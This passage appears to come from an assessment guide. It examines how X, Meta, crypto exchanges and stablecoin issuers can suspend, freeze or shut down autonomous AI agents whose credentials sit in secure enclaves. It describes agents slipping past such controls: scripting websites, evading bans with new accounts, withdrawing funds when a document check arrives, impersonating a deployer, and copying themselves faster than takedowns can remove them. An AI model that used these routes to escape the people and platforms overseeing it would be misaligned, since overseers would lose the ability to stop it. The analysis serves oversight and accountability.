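X can also withdraw the software's access to an account without suspending the account. Cancelling an access token cuts off one account, but cancelling an app's keys cuts off every account that posts through the app, so a project that runs all its agents through one app could have them all cut off at once. The old posts, including the wrong table, stay up. An enclave program that also holds the password could try to keep posting by scripting the website, but X punishes that with a permanent ban.

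Hu and Rong also found that in 2025 X required accounts using its API to keep a verified phone number on record, but a handover normally deletes the number. If X enforced this rule against an enclave agent, the builders would have to give up API access or let somebody attach a phone, which would reopen a recovery route.

Changing the API rules for everyone can have a similar effect. X tightened its rules for automated replies in February 2026, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026). Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original Spore.fun agent made between January and April 2025, and 16,268 of them were replies to other accounts. A strict limit on replies would have blocked most of that agent's posts without anyone at X looking at its profile.

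Suspension disables the whole account, temporarily or permanently. Nobody can post from it, and X hides the profile and the old posts. The harbour master should ask for a suspension if X won't remove the wrong table.

X may also suspend other accounts that it attributes to the same holder. Hu and Rong count thirteen descendants of the original Spore.fun agent over four generations, and the project has each agent create its own X login inside its enclave. The builders regard these as separate agents, but X might treat them as one operator with fourteen accounts that advertise related tokens, and could suspend them all along with the developers' own accounts.

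| Measure | Who can still post | Old posts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced reach | The agent | Visible, but X shows them to fewer people | X changes its mind |
| Lock | Nobody | Usually visible | Someone passes the check |
| API access withdrawn | Anyone who logs in by hand | Visible | X restores access |
| Suspension | Nobody | Hidden | The term runs out, or X reverses the decision |
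| Suspension of linked accounts | Nobody, on any of them | Hidden | X reverses the decision for each account |

### How X finds accounts to suspend

Most suspension cases probably start with X's own filters, which respond to what an account does on X. The filters have no access to the enclave and don't process attestations, so an attestation doesn't help the agent.

In July 2026 Bier, X's head of product, announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts for automating replies with chatbots. According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, his reason was that X exists to provide "an authentic pulse on humanity" and that accounts run by unsupervised AI work against this. He said most of the accounts were posting commentary on AI to build a following and attract paid promotion.

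The reason for the sweep should worry builders of enclave agents more than the number of accounts, because they advertise having no human in the loop. X's written rules are more permissive. They allow labelled bots and, with approval, AI-written replies, so a builder who had followed them could cite them against Bier. But X sets its filters by its current priorities, and an agent that mostly replies to strangers looks very much like the accounts in that sweep.

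### Starting a case from outside

The easiest way to start a case is to report the account in X's app. The harbour master could report the tide table, but a wrong table may not break any of X's rules, and X's staff can't be expected to know when high water is. He would do better to report a breach that X can check itself, such as a missing bot label or a scripted handover that the builders have described.

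If he is in the European Union, he can also use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a host of content they consider illegal, and the host has to decide on the notice and tell the sender its decision. A mistaken tide table probably isn't illegal in itself, but one that impersonated the harbour authority might be.

Although X regards Lena as the account holder, it won't deactivate the account for her unless she still has a phone number that was once on it. Without one, she can report the account as any stranger could. She could also truthfully tell X that her program scripted the website during the handover. This would give X a reason to ban the account permanently, but X might then suspend her personal account as well.

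A court or the police can address X directly. Article 9 of the Digital Services Act requires an order against illegal content to include its legal basis, the reasons for it and enough information to find the content, and the platform must report what it did. An order to Lena would achieve much less, because she could prove that she can't delete anything, and the court would have to turn to X anyway.

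### X's figures for suspensions

X has published several large numbers, and nobody outside the company has checked any of them.

De Wolfe's *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts* reports that X suspended more than 800 million accounts in a year for breaking its rules on manipulation. It quotes a vaguer figure from Wifredo Fernández, who works on government affairs for X's parent company and told British members of parliament that X suspended "several hundred million accounts" in 2024. X has about 300 million monthly users, so most of the suspended accounts can't have been established ones with real followings. Presumably spammers created them in bulk and X removed them quickly.

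In April 2026 Bier said that X was suspending up to 208 bots a minute and that the rate was rising, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). That would be about 109 million a year, far below Fernández's total, or roughly 1,500 a minute. The figures probably differ because Bier was writing about reply bots and Fernández about every kind of manipulation. July's 42,000 chatbot accounts equal less than three and a half hours of suspensions at the April rate.

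The figures show that X can suspend accounts in very large numbers, too fast for staff to examine each case beforehand. They don't give the odds that X will suspend a particular enclave agent, because an account with a year of posts and a few thousand followers has little in common with most of the 800 million.

### Mistakes at X and Meta

In March 2026 many users complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had done little more than like posts and scroll. Bier replied that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about twelve hours, and that X had restored 99 percent of them.

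He didn't say how many accounts the filter had flagged, so the remaining one percent could be a handful or many thousands. The bug also can't explain every complaint that PiunikaWeb collected. The complaints had been building up for days, and one user had lost an account with 249,000 followers more than four months earlier. Other users had received emails saying that X had restored their accounts, but they still couldn't use them. It isn't clear whether X counted those accounts among the 99 percent.

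An enclave agent caught by this bug would probably have fared as well as anyone else, since X seems to have restored the accounts in bulk. It would have had more trouble with a mistake that affected only its own account and that someone had to contest.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation into bans on Facebook and Instagram. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta told her she had broken its fraud rules. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

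Athenia Rodney's case is closer to an agent's. Hackers took over the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a group she has run for 17 years, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. An agent would have no identity documents to send.

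Meta says its new moderation software makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than its human staff and catches 10 percent more violations. It also says older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Both claims may be true, but Meta measured the improvement itself, and a 13 percent reduction means little without knowing how often the staff were wrong.

### Eliza Labs and X

Spore.fun's agents run on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building AI agents. In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs, which makes ElizaOS, and its founder, Shaw Walters. They sued X in the federal court in San Francisco on 27 August.

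Their complaint describes a commercial dispute. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025), they said that X had pressed them in the preceding weeks to buy an enterprise licence for $50,000 a month, and that they had declined. They claimed that X then suspended both accounts without warning and launched copies of their products after obtaining technical information from them. X's sister company xAI released an AI companion called Ani in July. The Block asked X for comment, but its article contains none.

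The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* adds that X had sent Eliza Labs a cease-and-desist order. The company says it complied and that X still refused to reactivate the accounts. Walters claimed that X later asked for access to the framework, documentation and implementation details in return for reinstatement, and then stopped answering.

This is only one side's account. The existence of the order suggests that X had some legal grievance, perhaps over how Eliza Labs used the API, and a platform that charges for access has an ordinary reason to pursue a company that built its business on the free version. The complaint also alleged the link between the licence and the ban more tentatively than the headlines suggested. MLex's *Software developer hits X Corp. with US antitrust claims over de-platforming* (2025) quotes it as alleging a "quid pro quo" on "information and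 belief", the phrase American lawyers use for something their client believes but doesn't know at first hand.

No court ruled on any of it. X asked to move the case to Texas because its terms of service require disputes to go there, and the San Francisco court agreed that Eliza Labs had accepted that clause (Law360, *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation*, 2025, entry for 27 October). Two months later both sides agreed to drop the case (MLex, *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*). The Texas court granted Eliza Labs' motion to dismiss its own antitrust claims "with prejudice", meaning that it can't bring them again (MLex, *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court*, 29 December 2025). The parties may have settled, but MLex's summaries mention neither a payment nor the return of the accounts.

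The accounts belonged to a company and a man, and no enclave was involved. The case is still a useful warning because the owners were among the best placed in the field to fight a suspension. They had lawyers, meetings at X's headquarters and a token project that had been worth more than $2 billion in January. Their accounts were still suspended when they went to court more than two months later, and their first loss there was over which court would hear the case. An agent would have none of these advantages, and it depends just as much on a company that sells competing products.

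### Appealing to X

A suspended user may be able to appeal through a screen or form that appears at login, according to Roboin. One user told Bier that he got his account back about twelve hours after pressing the button to request a review. Other users told PiunikaWeb that X had refused their appeals within seconds, which suggests that no person had read them.

After a handover, only the enclave program can log in, so only the program can use this form, and its developer would have to plan for that in advance. To appeal, TEE_HEE's program would have had to use a scripted browser to open X's website, find the form and submit an explanation. Scripting the website is itself a breach of X's rules.

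TEE_HEE had a remedy for suspension that its builders may not have intended. Its program was due to release the X password after seven days, so if X had suspended the account on the third day, a person could have logged in on the eighth and appealed. If the handover is permanent, nobody can log in to appeal. Builders could allow for appeals without giving up the handover by programming the agent to release its password only if X suspends the account. But then anyone who can provoke a suspension, perhaps by filing many reports, could also get a human back into the account, so the release condition would need as much care as the handover.

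An agent can write its own appeal. Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers, each with its own rules. On 7 September 2026, jaz (2026), an administrator of the Welsh server Toot Wales, complained of being "rules-lawyered" by an AI agent that had tried to create an account there. The agent had appealed against its suspension, writing, "I believe I was compliant with your policies", and argued that it had done none of the things the policy prohibits, such as mirroring content or posting hashtags automatically. It had also emailed the help line.

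The post doesn't explain how the administrator knew that the writer was an agent, who had launched it or whether the appeal succeeded. Taken at face value, the appeal is a competent legal argument that none of the rule's listed examples applies. It doesn't address whether AI agents were welcome as members of the server at all. Writing it also took the agent almost no effort, while a person had to read it and then the email.

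### Whether software can use European appeal rights

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU stronger rights than X's form does. Article 17 requires a host that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms to tell the user why. The explanation must include the facts and the rule the host relied on, whether software was involved in the decision, and how to challenge it.

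Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform electronically and free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which can't be left to software alone. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. That body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage in good faith and pay the body's fees if the user wins. Hanson lives in Portugal, so this option should have been open to her regardless of what Meta wrote about further reviews.

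These rights belong to a "recipient of the service", which the law defines as a natural or legal person who uses it. Software is neither, so an enclave agent has no rights under any of the three articles. A recipient must also be established or located in the EU, but running the enclave in a Frankfurt data centre doesn't make the agent a recipient.

Lena has a better claim if she lives in the EU. X could object that she no longer uses the account, since she can't log in. But X's terms make her responsible for what the account does, and X would look inconsistent if it held her responsible for a wrong table but rejected her complaint because she wasn't the user. She would have to identify herself. She would also have to learn of the decision in time, which could be difficult because X would send its reasons to the agent's mailbox.

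Two exceptions could weaken the deployer's position under the EU's Digital Services Act. A host doesn't have to give reasons when it removes deceptive commercial content posted in high volume. X might put a token-launching agent's posts in that category, but it probably wouldn't do the same with an agent that publishes tide tables. Small companies are also exempt from Articles 20 and 21 unless they run a very large platform, so a deployer may not get the same appeals procedure from a small Mastodon server.

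The harbour master may have more rights than the agent, which can't appeal to keep the account. If X leaves up something he reported as illegal, the law lets him use the same complaint procedure and the same outside body to appeal to have the account suspended.

One proposal is to give agents legal standing of their own. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a limited legal personality for agents that support themselves, so that an agent could be sued, fined or restrained by a court and required to carry insurance. The main purpose is to give victims someone to pursue. But an agent with legal personality would also count as a recipient under the Digital Services Act, and so would gain appeal rights. Qu and colleagues think the main danger is that deployers could hide behind the agent, and they would keep the people who enable or profit from it liable. Platforms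 would also object to the workload. One agent's appeal has already disrupted an administrator's evening, and software can file thousands of complaints, while Article 20 requires qualified people to supervise every answer.

### What a ban takes away and what it leaves

A ban takes away the agent's name, followers, private messages and old posts. Opening a new account to get round the ban breaks X's rules. The new account would also start without an audience and might face a check that only a person can pass. The agent may be unable to say where it has gone unless it has a website or an account elsewhere, and impostors can claim to be its new account.

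When X suspends an agent's account, the program in the enclave keeps running and any attestation remains valid. The agent's passwords still match X's records, but it can't use the account. Nous Research claimed that TEE_HEE had "exclusive ownership" of its X account. A ban would not have technically contradicted that claim, but nobody could have used the account. An agent's wallet is also unaffected, except for any money held at a firm that can freeze it.

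The effect of a ban therefore depends on where the agent does its harm. The tide-table agent does all of it on X, so a suspension completely solves the harbour master's problem. If X banned Marlin's account, its smart contract could keep accepting fees from callers for posts that never appear, unless the program checks for this. If X banned an agent that trades with token buyers' money, the agent could keep trading, and the buyers would lose the profile where they followed its activity.

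For agents that depend on an audience for money, a ban can do more than silence them. A Spore.fun agent advertises its token on X, pays the rent for its enclave out of the token's proceeds, and needs the token to do well. Qu and colleagues express the general condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*_op,

where E[*R*] is the revenue the agent expects over a period and *C*_op is what it costs to run over the same period, including the language model, the server, transaction fees and failed attempts. A ban doesn't touch the costs. It can reduce the revenue sharply if the money came from followers, and Qu and colleagues say that most such agents rely on a single source of income, usually a token.

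The agent can still pay its running costs from money it already holds. Hu and Rong put the original Spore.fun agent's wallet at $114,072 in May 2025. Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, the wallet would last about thirteen years, ignoring the rent for the enclave. It would run out much sooner if most of the balance were in the agent's own token, because a ban might well destroy the token's value.

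Spore.fun's developers had added a rule that would probably take effect sooner. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports a builder as saying that the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. X could therefore shut down such an agent without access to its machine, if suspending its account cost it its audience and its market value then fell for that long. Nobody seems to have tested this.

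### Whether anyone has banned an enclave agent

There appears to be no documented case of a platform suspending the account of an agent in an enclave. Hu and Rong followed the Spore.fun agents on X for four months and interviewed two of the developers. They describe X's post limits, phone requirement and policies as threats, but don't report that X used any of them against an agent.

This could mean that X tolerated the agents, but other explanations are possible. Few such agents have existed, and most of Spore.fun's didn't last long. Automated traders wiped out the first generation by buying up new tokens as soon as they appeared, and by May 2025 only the original agent was still active. It averaged about 140 posts a day, well under X's limit of 2,400. The study also ended before most of the enforcement described above, including the February 2026 restriction on automated replies and the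 July sweep. An agent that behaved the same way today would face a much larger risk of suspension.

### The claim that nobody can stop such agents

In setting out the builders' claim, Hu, Liu and Rong write that agents in enclaves are "designed to be unstoppable", so that "no higher power can control or shut them down", and that they can run for as long as they pay for computing. Their study draws on thirteen interviews with builders and researchers and ten recorded talks.

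The interviewees were less sure. A developer at a gaming studio said that an agent written entirely into blockchain contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that today "most agents (will) collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access." Two others also said an agent could be deactivated by withdrawing support. A manager at a finance company noted that the models aren't on a blockchain and that the agents deal with people on centralised platforms. Another developer said of his project, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". The interviews can't show what most builders think, because they covered only thirteen people recruited through contacts in a small field. Still, the interviewees had a professional interest in the idea and were conceding its limits.

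Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agent", which can mean the program, its wallet or the public figure with a name and followers. The builders' claim is about the program, and even there it needs qualifying. Allen and colleagues say that an agent lacks "execution autonomy" when an administrator can shut down its server, and Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch. The claim is false for the public figure on X.

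Qu and colleagues defend a more careful version. They accept that an agent tied to one host or to an account that requires an identity has a "choke point". They expect later agents to escape it by copying themselves, and say that a family of copies persists when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

that is, when new copies come online faster than others can remove them. On this view, control by platforms can make such agents rarer but can't prevent them from existing.

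That may be right about programs, which are easy to copy, but it works badly for accounts. A copy of the tide-table program on a second server doesn't bring the followers with it, and it needs a new account that can get through X's checks. The best evidence for the other side is a human spammer who, Bier said, changed methods forty times in six months as X blocked each one. Bier also said that X now needs 12 to 18 hours to respond. The spammer changed methods every four or five days, so at X's current speed each method would work for less than a fifth of the time. The spammer kept going by using disposable accounts, which are no use to an agent whose value lies in being recognisably the same one.

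An enclave agent would also find it harder to change methods than the spammer did. Followers trust it because they can check its code against the attestation. If the builders can change the code after each ban, followers have to check each new version and trust whoever can replace it. If the builders can't change the code, X only needs to block the agent once.

Confirming that an agent has stopped is harder than banning its account. A developer at a cloud provider told Hu and colleagues that it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good. After X closes an account, it doesn't know whether the program is still running. If the agent's blockchain address is known, an outsider can at least watch that address for new transactions.

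## Assessing accounts at exchanges and payment firms

Lena could open the tide-table account on X without proving who she was, but a cryptocurrency exchange, which trades tokens for its customers, has to know who she is. A program in an enclave can't remove her name from the exchange's files after a handover. Accounts at exchanges are also usually custodial, meaning the exchange holds the customer's tokens.

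### The name on the account

The duty to know the customer comes from laws against money laundering. In the United States, crypto exchanges generally count as money transmitters, and a Treasury rule, 31 CFR 1022.210, requires money transmitters to have procedures for verifying customers' identity. In the European Union, Directive 2015/849 requires a firm to identify each customer and check the identity against reliable documents or data. If the firm can't do this, it must refuse the account or end the relationship. Most of these EU duties move to a new regulation in July 2027.

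In Europe, if a company opens the account, the exchange or payment firm still has to find out which person ultimately owns or controls the company. If it finds nobody, it records a senior manager instead. American rules require banks and brokers to identify a company's main owners but are less specific about money transmitters.

The exchanges pass these duties on to their customers. Binance's *Privacy Notice* cites "Know Your Customer" obligations as a reason for collecting identity details, and Kraken, another large exchange, says it can't begin or continue its services without such details. Kraken's *Terms of Service*, updated in June 2026, cover most countries, while its *EEA Terms of Service* (2026) cover the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Both require a customer to be a person old enough to make a contract or a validly existing legal entity, and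 to have a current email address, mobile number and street address. A handover that deleted the phone number, as TEE_HEE's program did on X, would break one of these conditions.

A company can let other people operate its account, but in the EEA Kraken requires their full legal names, which a program doesn't have. Binance Junior lets a customer open a sub-account on behalf of a human child, and Binance may ask for information about the child.

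### Whether the money can belong to the agent

The claim that an agent owns its exchange balance conflicts with what the deployer promised the exchange. Kraken's customers, for example, promise not to use their accounts for anyone else's benefit. In the EEA, they also promise to act solely in their own name and that the money and tokens they deposit belong exclusively to them. The account is personal, and nobody can assign it to anyone else.

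If Lena keeps the agent's money in such an account, either the money is hers and the builders' claim is false, or she has told Kraken something untrue. Kraken treats an untrue statement that the customer fails to correct as an "event of default", which allows it to suspend the account without warning.

Moving tokens between the exchange and the agent's own wallet causes a similar difficulty. Outside the EEA, Kraken forbids transfers to or from wallets that the customer doesn't own or control. In the EEA, it may ask her to confirm that she controls an address. If only the enclave knows the wallet's key, Lena can't sign anything to confirm this. Outside the EEA, she could argue that she owns the wallet without controlling it, but that would contradict what the builders tell the agent's followers.

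### What the deployer can do without the password

Suppose Lena ignored all this and the program in the enclave replaced the password and login codes of an exchange account in her name. If the exchange were Kraken, it would already have verified her identity as its customer. For an X account, by contrast, staff would consider her claim only if she had a phone number that was once on the account.

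Outside the EEA, Kraken customers can update their email address and mobile number by logging in or by sending the new details to support staff. In the EEA, a customer can close her account at any time through a support form, although Kraken may check her identity before she can withdraw anything. Kraken doesn't say in its terms how staff would check such requests, but they would presumably start with the documents on file, and Lena has the originals. So even if a handover keeps her from knowing the password, she can probably regain access or withdraw the money by proving her identity.

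An assessor should also add Google and Apple sign-in to the access map. If a customer opens a Kraken account with a password and later signs in through a Google or Apple account with the same verified email address or phone number, Kraken may link the two after security checks. A deployer who still has the matching Google account might be able to sign in through it.

The deployer's death also matters, because Hu and Fangting write about agents meant to outlive their owners. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes Binance.US as saying it will freeze an account if it has reason to believe the customer has died, and keep it frozen until an estate representative or beneficiary supplies the legal documents. In the EEA, Kraken lists a customer's death as an event of default. An agent that kept its savings at such a firm would lose access to them, and Lena's heirs could claim them.

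### What the firm can do, and with how much warning

Identifying the customer at the start is only the first check. In the EEA, Kraken may verify her identity again at any time, for example by asking for a passport or proof of address, and may suspend the account if she doesn't answer by the deadline. It may also ask where her money came from. For the other steps, the amount of warning depends on where the customer lives:

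| Kraken's step | Warning outside the EEA | Warning in the EEA |
|---|---|---|
| Block a withdrawal or trade | None | None after an event of default |
| Suspend the account | None | None after an event of default, if the law requires it, or if Kraken reasonably thinks it needs to protect itself |
| Close the account for any reason it likes | None | Two months |
| Return the balance after closing | Kraken contacts the customer, unless she owes fees or it suspects misconduct | The customer normally gets up to 15 days to withdraw |

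Kraken's broad powers outside the EEA aren't unusual. According to ConductAtlas's 1 October 2026 copy of its terms, Coinbase may "in our sole discretion" suspend or terminate any account, or stop it from sending tokens.

In the EEA, Kraken promises to explain a suspension unless doing so would be unlawful or weaken its security. The exception matters because firms in the EU and the United States must report suspicious transactions to the authorities without telling the customer. If an agent's withdrawals stop without explanation, it may be under investigation or a filter may have made a mistake, and neither the agent nor its followers can tell which.

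Courts can also order the firm to act. Kraken says it won't sell or transfer a customer's tokens except on the customer's instructions, under its terms, or as required by "a facially valid court order", meaning one that looks valid on its face. If an agent cheated someone, the victim could ask a court to order the exchange to freeze the balance, without having to find the enclave or know who wrote the program.

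A customer who disputes the firm's decision has better options in Europe. Outside Europe, Kraken sends most disputes to confidential arbitration in San Francisco and limits its liability to $100. In the EEA, its liability limit is generally the value of the account, and customers can take complaints about most core services to Ireland's financial ombudsman. Lena would have to make the complaint herself in either case.

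### Keys that let a program trade

A program normally trades using an API key, which works much like an access token on X. The customer creates the key in her account settings, and exchanges generally let her choose whether it can read balances, place trades or withdraw money. Many also let her restrict the key to certain internet addresses and approve withdrawal addresses in advance.

As with a token, whoever can log in can cancel the key. If the program also took over the login and created the key itself, Lena would have to go through support staff. In both cases, Kraken can make the key useless, because it may limit or refuse trades and withdrawals at any time without notice.

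A key that can trade but not withdraw protects the money less than it seems to. A program could still send money to an accomplice through an ordinary trade, by buying an obscure token from him at ten times its usual price. A deployer can firmly limit her losses by keeping only a small balance in the account the program uses.

It is also unclear how much automation Kraken permits. Kraken forbids customers to use bots, scripts or "any other forms of automation" on its services, but it also explains how it executes orders that arrive through its API, which exists for software. It can hardly mean the ban literally, but it could cite the ban to justify removing an agent. An assessor should look for separate API terms or written permission.

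### What a balance at a firm is worth

Exchanges usually don't hold each customer's tokens at a separate address. Kraken may pool many customers' tokens at addresses it controls and record each customer's share in its own ledger. Followers therefore can't look up an agent's exchange balance on the blockchain, as they could a wallet's balance.

The customer has a claim on the firm, and the firm's terms can decide what kind of claim it is. For example, Celsius paid customers rewards on the cryptocurrency they deposited. When it went bankrupt in July 2022, about 600,000 accounts in its Earn programme held tokens worth about $4.2 billion. The customers wanted their tokens back, but Celsius argued that it owned the tokens.

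On 4 January 2023, Judge Martin Glenn of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for Celsius on who owned the deposits in its Earn accounts. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets*, he treated ownership as a question of contract law. Celsius's terms, then in their eighth version, gave it "all right and title" to the deposits, including the right to sell or lend them. They also warned that customers might have only a creditor's rights if Celsius went bankrupt.

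The judge found that Celsius's terms unambiguously transferred ownership of the deposits to the company, although the same terms repeatedly called the deposits loans. Customers said the chief executive had told the public that the tokens remained theirs. Several states added that customers could withdraw whenever they liked, so they wouldn't have understood a deposit as a transfer of ownership. The ruling made the customers unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left, and the judge expected that there wouldn't be enough to repay everyone in full. He also allowed Celsius to sell stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, to help pay for the bankruptcy.

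The ruling concerned Celsius's Earn accounts, so it doesn't mean that every exchange owns its customers' tokens. The court left Celsius's separate custody accounts for later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2023), individual Earn customers could still try to show that the terms didn't bind them. Kraken, unlike Celsius, says that customers keep ownership of their tokens, but it warns that "a court may disagree" and let Kraken's creditors claim them.

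Ordinary money at a payment firm is simpler, because EU law defines electronic money as a claim on the company that issued it. That company owes 500 euros to a customer with 500 euros in such an account. A customer with tokens in custody may legally own them, but she still needs the firm to send them to her.

An agent told to earn a return on its savings might choose a programme like Earn, as Celsius's customers did. A careful deployer would restrict the agent to plain custody, or read the ownership clause of each rewards programme before the handover. She would also need to watch for changes to the terms. Celsius went through eight versions in a little over four years, and the last took effect three months before its bankruptcy.

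### Agents that pay through a person's account

Banks and card companies can now let agents spend money without treating them as customers. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme that gives an agent a substitute for the card number. Only that agent can use the substitute, and the cardholder decides what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. In September 2025 Google announced a payment protocol in which the user signs a digital mandate describing the permitted purchase, so that a shop and a bank can check whether she authorised it.

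Exchanges are also adding ways to trade without opening their apps. Kraken's 2026 terms cover instructions that customers send through outside messaging apps. The customer remains responsible, because Kraken treats everything done through an account as the customer's own action.

In all these arrangements the verified person sets the limits and can withdraw her permission. Her bank or exchange can also refuse a payment within those limits. These products suit a person who wants help with shopping or trading, and they are almost the opposite of handing an account over to the agent.

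Putting such a payment credential in an enclave would stop the deployer from copying it, but she could still phone her bank and cancel it. If builders advertise an agent that has its own payment card, the assessor should ask whose bank account pays the bill, because that person or company can almost certainly stop the card.

### Five ether and a request for documents

Suppose the tide-table agent has received 5 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in donations and keeps it at Kraken, in an account in the name of Lena, who lives in the EEA. The program has the password and a key that can withdraw to the agent's own wallet, whose address was approved before the handover. Kraken then emails the agent's mailbox, asking within two weeks for a passport, proof of address and an explanation of where the ETH came from. Kraken's terms allow it to treat Lena as having received the email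 even if the program never tells her.

**Lena answers and says the ETH is hers.** She sends her passport and explains that people donated to a tide-table bot she built. If Kraken accepts this, the program can carry on as before. But Lena has now told a regulated firm that the money is hers, and she could withdraw the ETH and close the account. People who thought they were donating to an independent agent have in effect given 5 ETH to Lena.

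**Lena answers and says the ETH belongs to the agent.** Kraken can't accept software as the owner, and her answer contradicts what she promised when she opened the account. It can suspend the account and end the contract. She would normally have up to 15 days to withdraw the balance, after which Kraken sends it to a linked wallet or bank account. If the linked wallet is the agent's, the agent might receive the ETH. But Kraken may first ask her to confirm that she controls the wallet, which she can't do, and it may freeze the balance if it thinks the law requires that.

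**The program could answer in Lena's name** if she left a scan of her passport in the enclave. The scan might satisfy a document check, but a program couldn't pass a liveness check. If Kraken noticed, it could treat the answer as fraud and freeze the money, and Lena would have to explain why her software had impersonated her.

If nobody answers within the two weeks, Kraken may suspend the account. If it then closes the account, the ETH is handled as in the second case. For a customer outside the EEA, Kraken may eventually have to hand a balance it cannot return to the authorities as unclaimed property, possibly after selling the ETH. The named customer would be the one entitled to claim the proceeds.

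**The program withdraws the 5 ETH as soon as the email arrives.** This might work if Kraken hasn't already blocked withdrawals. Kraken can hold or cancel the transfer while it is still processing it, but can't reverse it once the Ethereum network has confirmed the payment. A money launderer might also empty an account right after a request for documents, so Kraken could well report the withdrawal, and the report would name Lena.

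## Assessing wallets and identities controlled by a key alone

If the program withdraws the 5 ETH before Kraken blocks it, the money goes to an address with no customer file, so Lena can't recover it with her passport or a letter to support staff. Only a signature made with the address's private key can move the ETH out.

### How the network accepts a payment

A program creates an Ethereum account by generating a random number to serve as the account's private key, according to the documentation of web3.py, a software library for Ethereum. The key has 256 bits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, too many to guess. Software then computes a public key from the private key, and the address from the public key. Nobody has to register the address, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse these calculations.

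To pay someone, the program writes a transaction *T* that states the recipient, the amount, the highest fee it will pay and a serial number, and signs it with the key. Nethereum's *Transaction Signing and Recovery* shows how anyone can work out the sender's address from the signed transaction alone. The network's computers do this too. In simplified form, they accept *T* as a payment from address *a* if

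signer(*T*) = *a*,

serial(*T*) = the next serial number of *a*,

balance(*a*) ≥ amount + highest fee.

The serial number prevents a recipient from submitting the same signed payment twice. The third condition means that an address can't spend its last coin, because it also has to cover the fee. Ethereum's documentation page *Transactions* gives an example in which sending 1 ETH costs another 0.0042 ETH.

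None of the conditions requires a person to be involved. The network can't check whether a human controls an address, though the documentation describes such an address as an account "managed by a human". A key in an enclave works as well as one in somebody's phone. Once the conditions are met, a validator (one of the computers that assemble the ledger) adds the payment to a block. The block later becomes final, after which changing it would take an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars.

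### What follows for the three powers

Anyone who has the key can use the address. The address is computed from the key, so nobody can lock out other holders by replacing the key. A thief who copies it can therefore spend from the address permanently, as can the agent. The agent's only defence is to move the money to a new address before the thief does.

A deployer can't reliably hand over an existing wallet, because they may have kept a copy of the key. TEE_HEE's program could replace an X password that its builders knew, but a program can't make a copied wallet key useless. It has to generate the key itself inside the enclave, as TEE_HEE's did. The attestation should then contain the wallet's address, so that followers can tell they are paying the right one. Nous Research mentions only the X username in the attestation field where the address would go.

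A builder may offer to prove sole key control by having the agent sign a message with today's date. The signature proves that somebody has the key now, but not that there is only one copy. Evidence for that has to come from the attestation and the source code.

Nobody can simply decide to freeze the address. If one validator leaves out a transaction, another can include it. Lena can still stop the agent from spending by switching off its machine. If the program kept no protected copy of the key, the money then stays at the address forever, visible to everyone. TEE_HEE's planned release after seven days would not have helped, because the builders designed the program to print the account credentials but never reveal the wallet key.

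A key service like Marlin's would prevent that loss, but anyone who got the key out of the service could empty the wallet, and no company could restore the money. Builders have to choose between the risk of losing the key and the risk of somebody else getting it.

### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

ETH is built into the Ethereum network, while USDC and USDT are stablecoins pegged to the US dollar, each with a smart contract that records how many tokens every address holds. To send USDC, the agent signs an Ethereum transaction that calls the contract to update its records. The network accepts the signature as usual, but the contract then applies its own rules.

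Circle, the American company that issues USDC, publishes those rules. The contract keeps a blacklist, and an address on it can neither send nor receive USDC. Circle can also pause all transfers everywhere, and it can replace the contract's code, so the present list of powers isn't a limit on future ones. It controls every administrative role. BlockSec's *1.26 Billion Frozen* describes the corresponding functions at Tether, which issues USDT:

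| What the issuer can do | USDC | USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | `blacklist` | `addBlackList` |
| Lift the block | `unblacklist` | `removeBlackList` |
| Destroy the blocked tokens | No function; a minter can destroy only tokens it holds itself | `destroyBlackFunds` |

Tether can destroy a thief's tokens and issue the same number to the victim. This in effect transfers the money without a signature from either of them, although the thief still has the address and the key.

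Tether and Circle both used their blacklists after the theft of about $6.34 billion in assets from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Tether says it froze more than 1.5 billion USDT within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). It says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT to date and returned about 1.2 billion of that to victims and law enforcement by issuing new tokens. Circle froze about $1.1 billion in USDC. F-NEWS's *Nach dem Binance-Hack* points out that Circle needs neither the private key nor access to the owner's device to do this, so it does not need access to an enclave that holds the key either.

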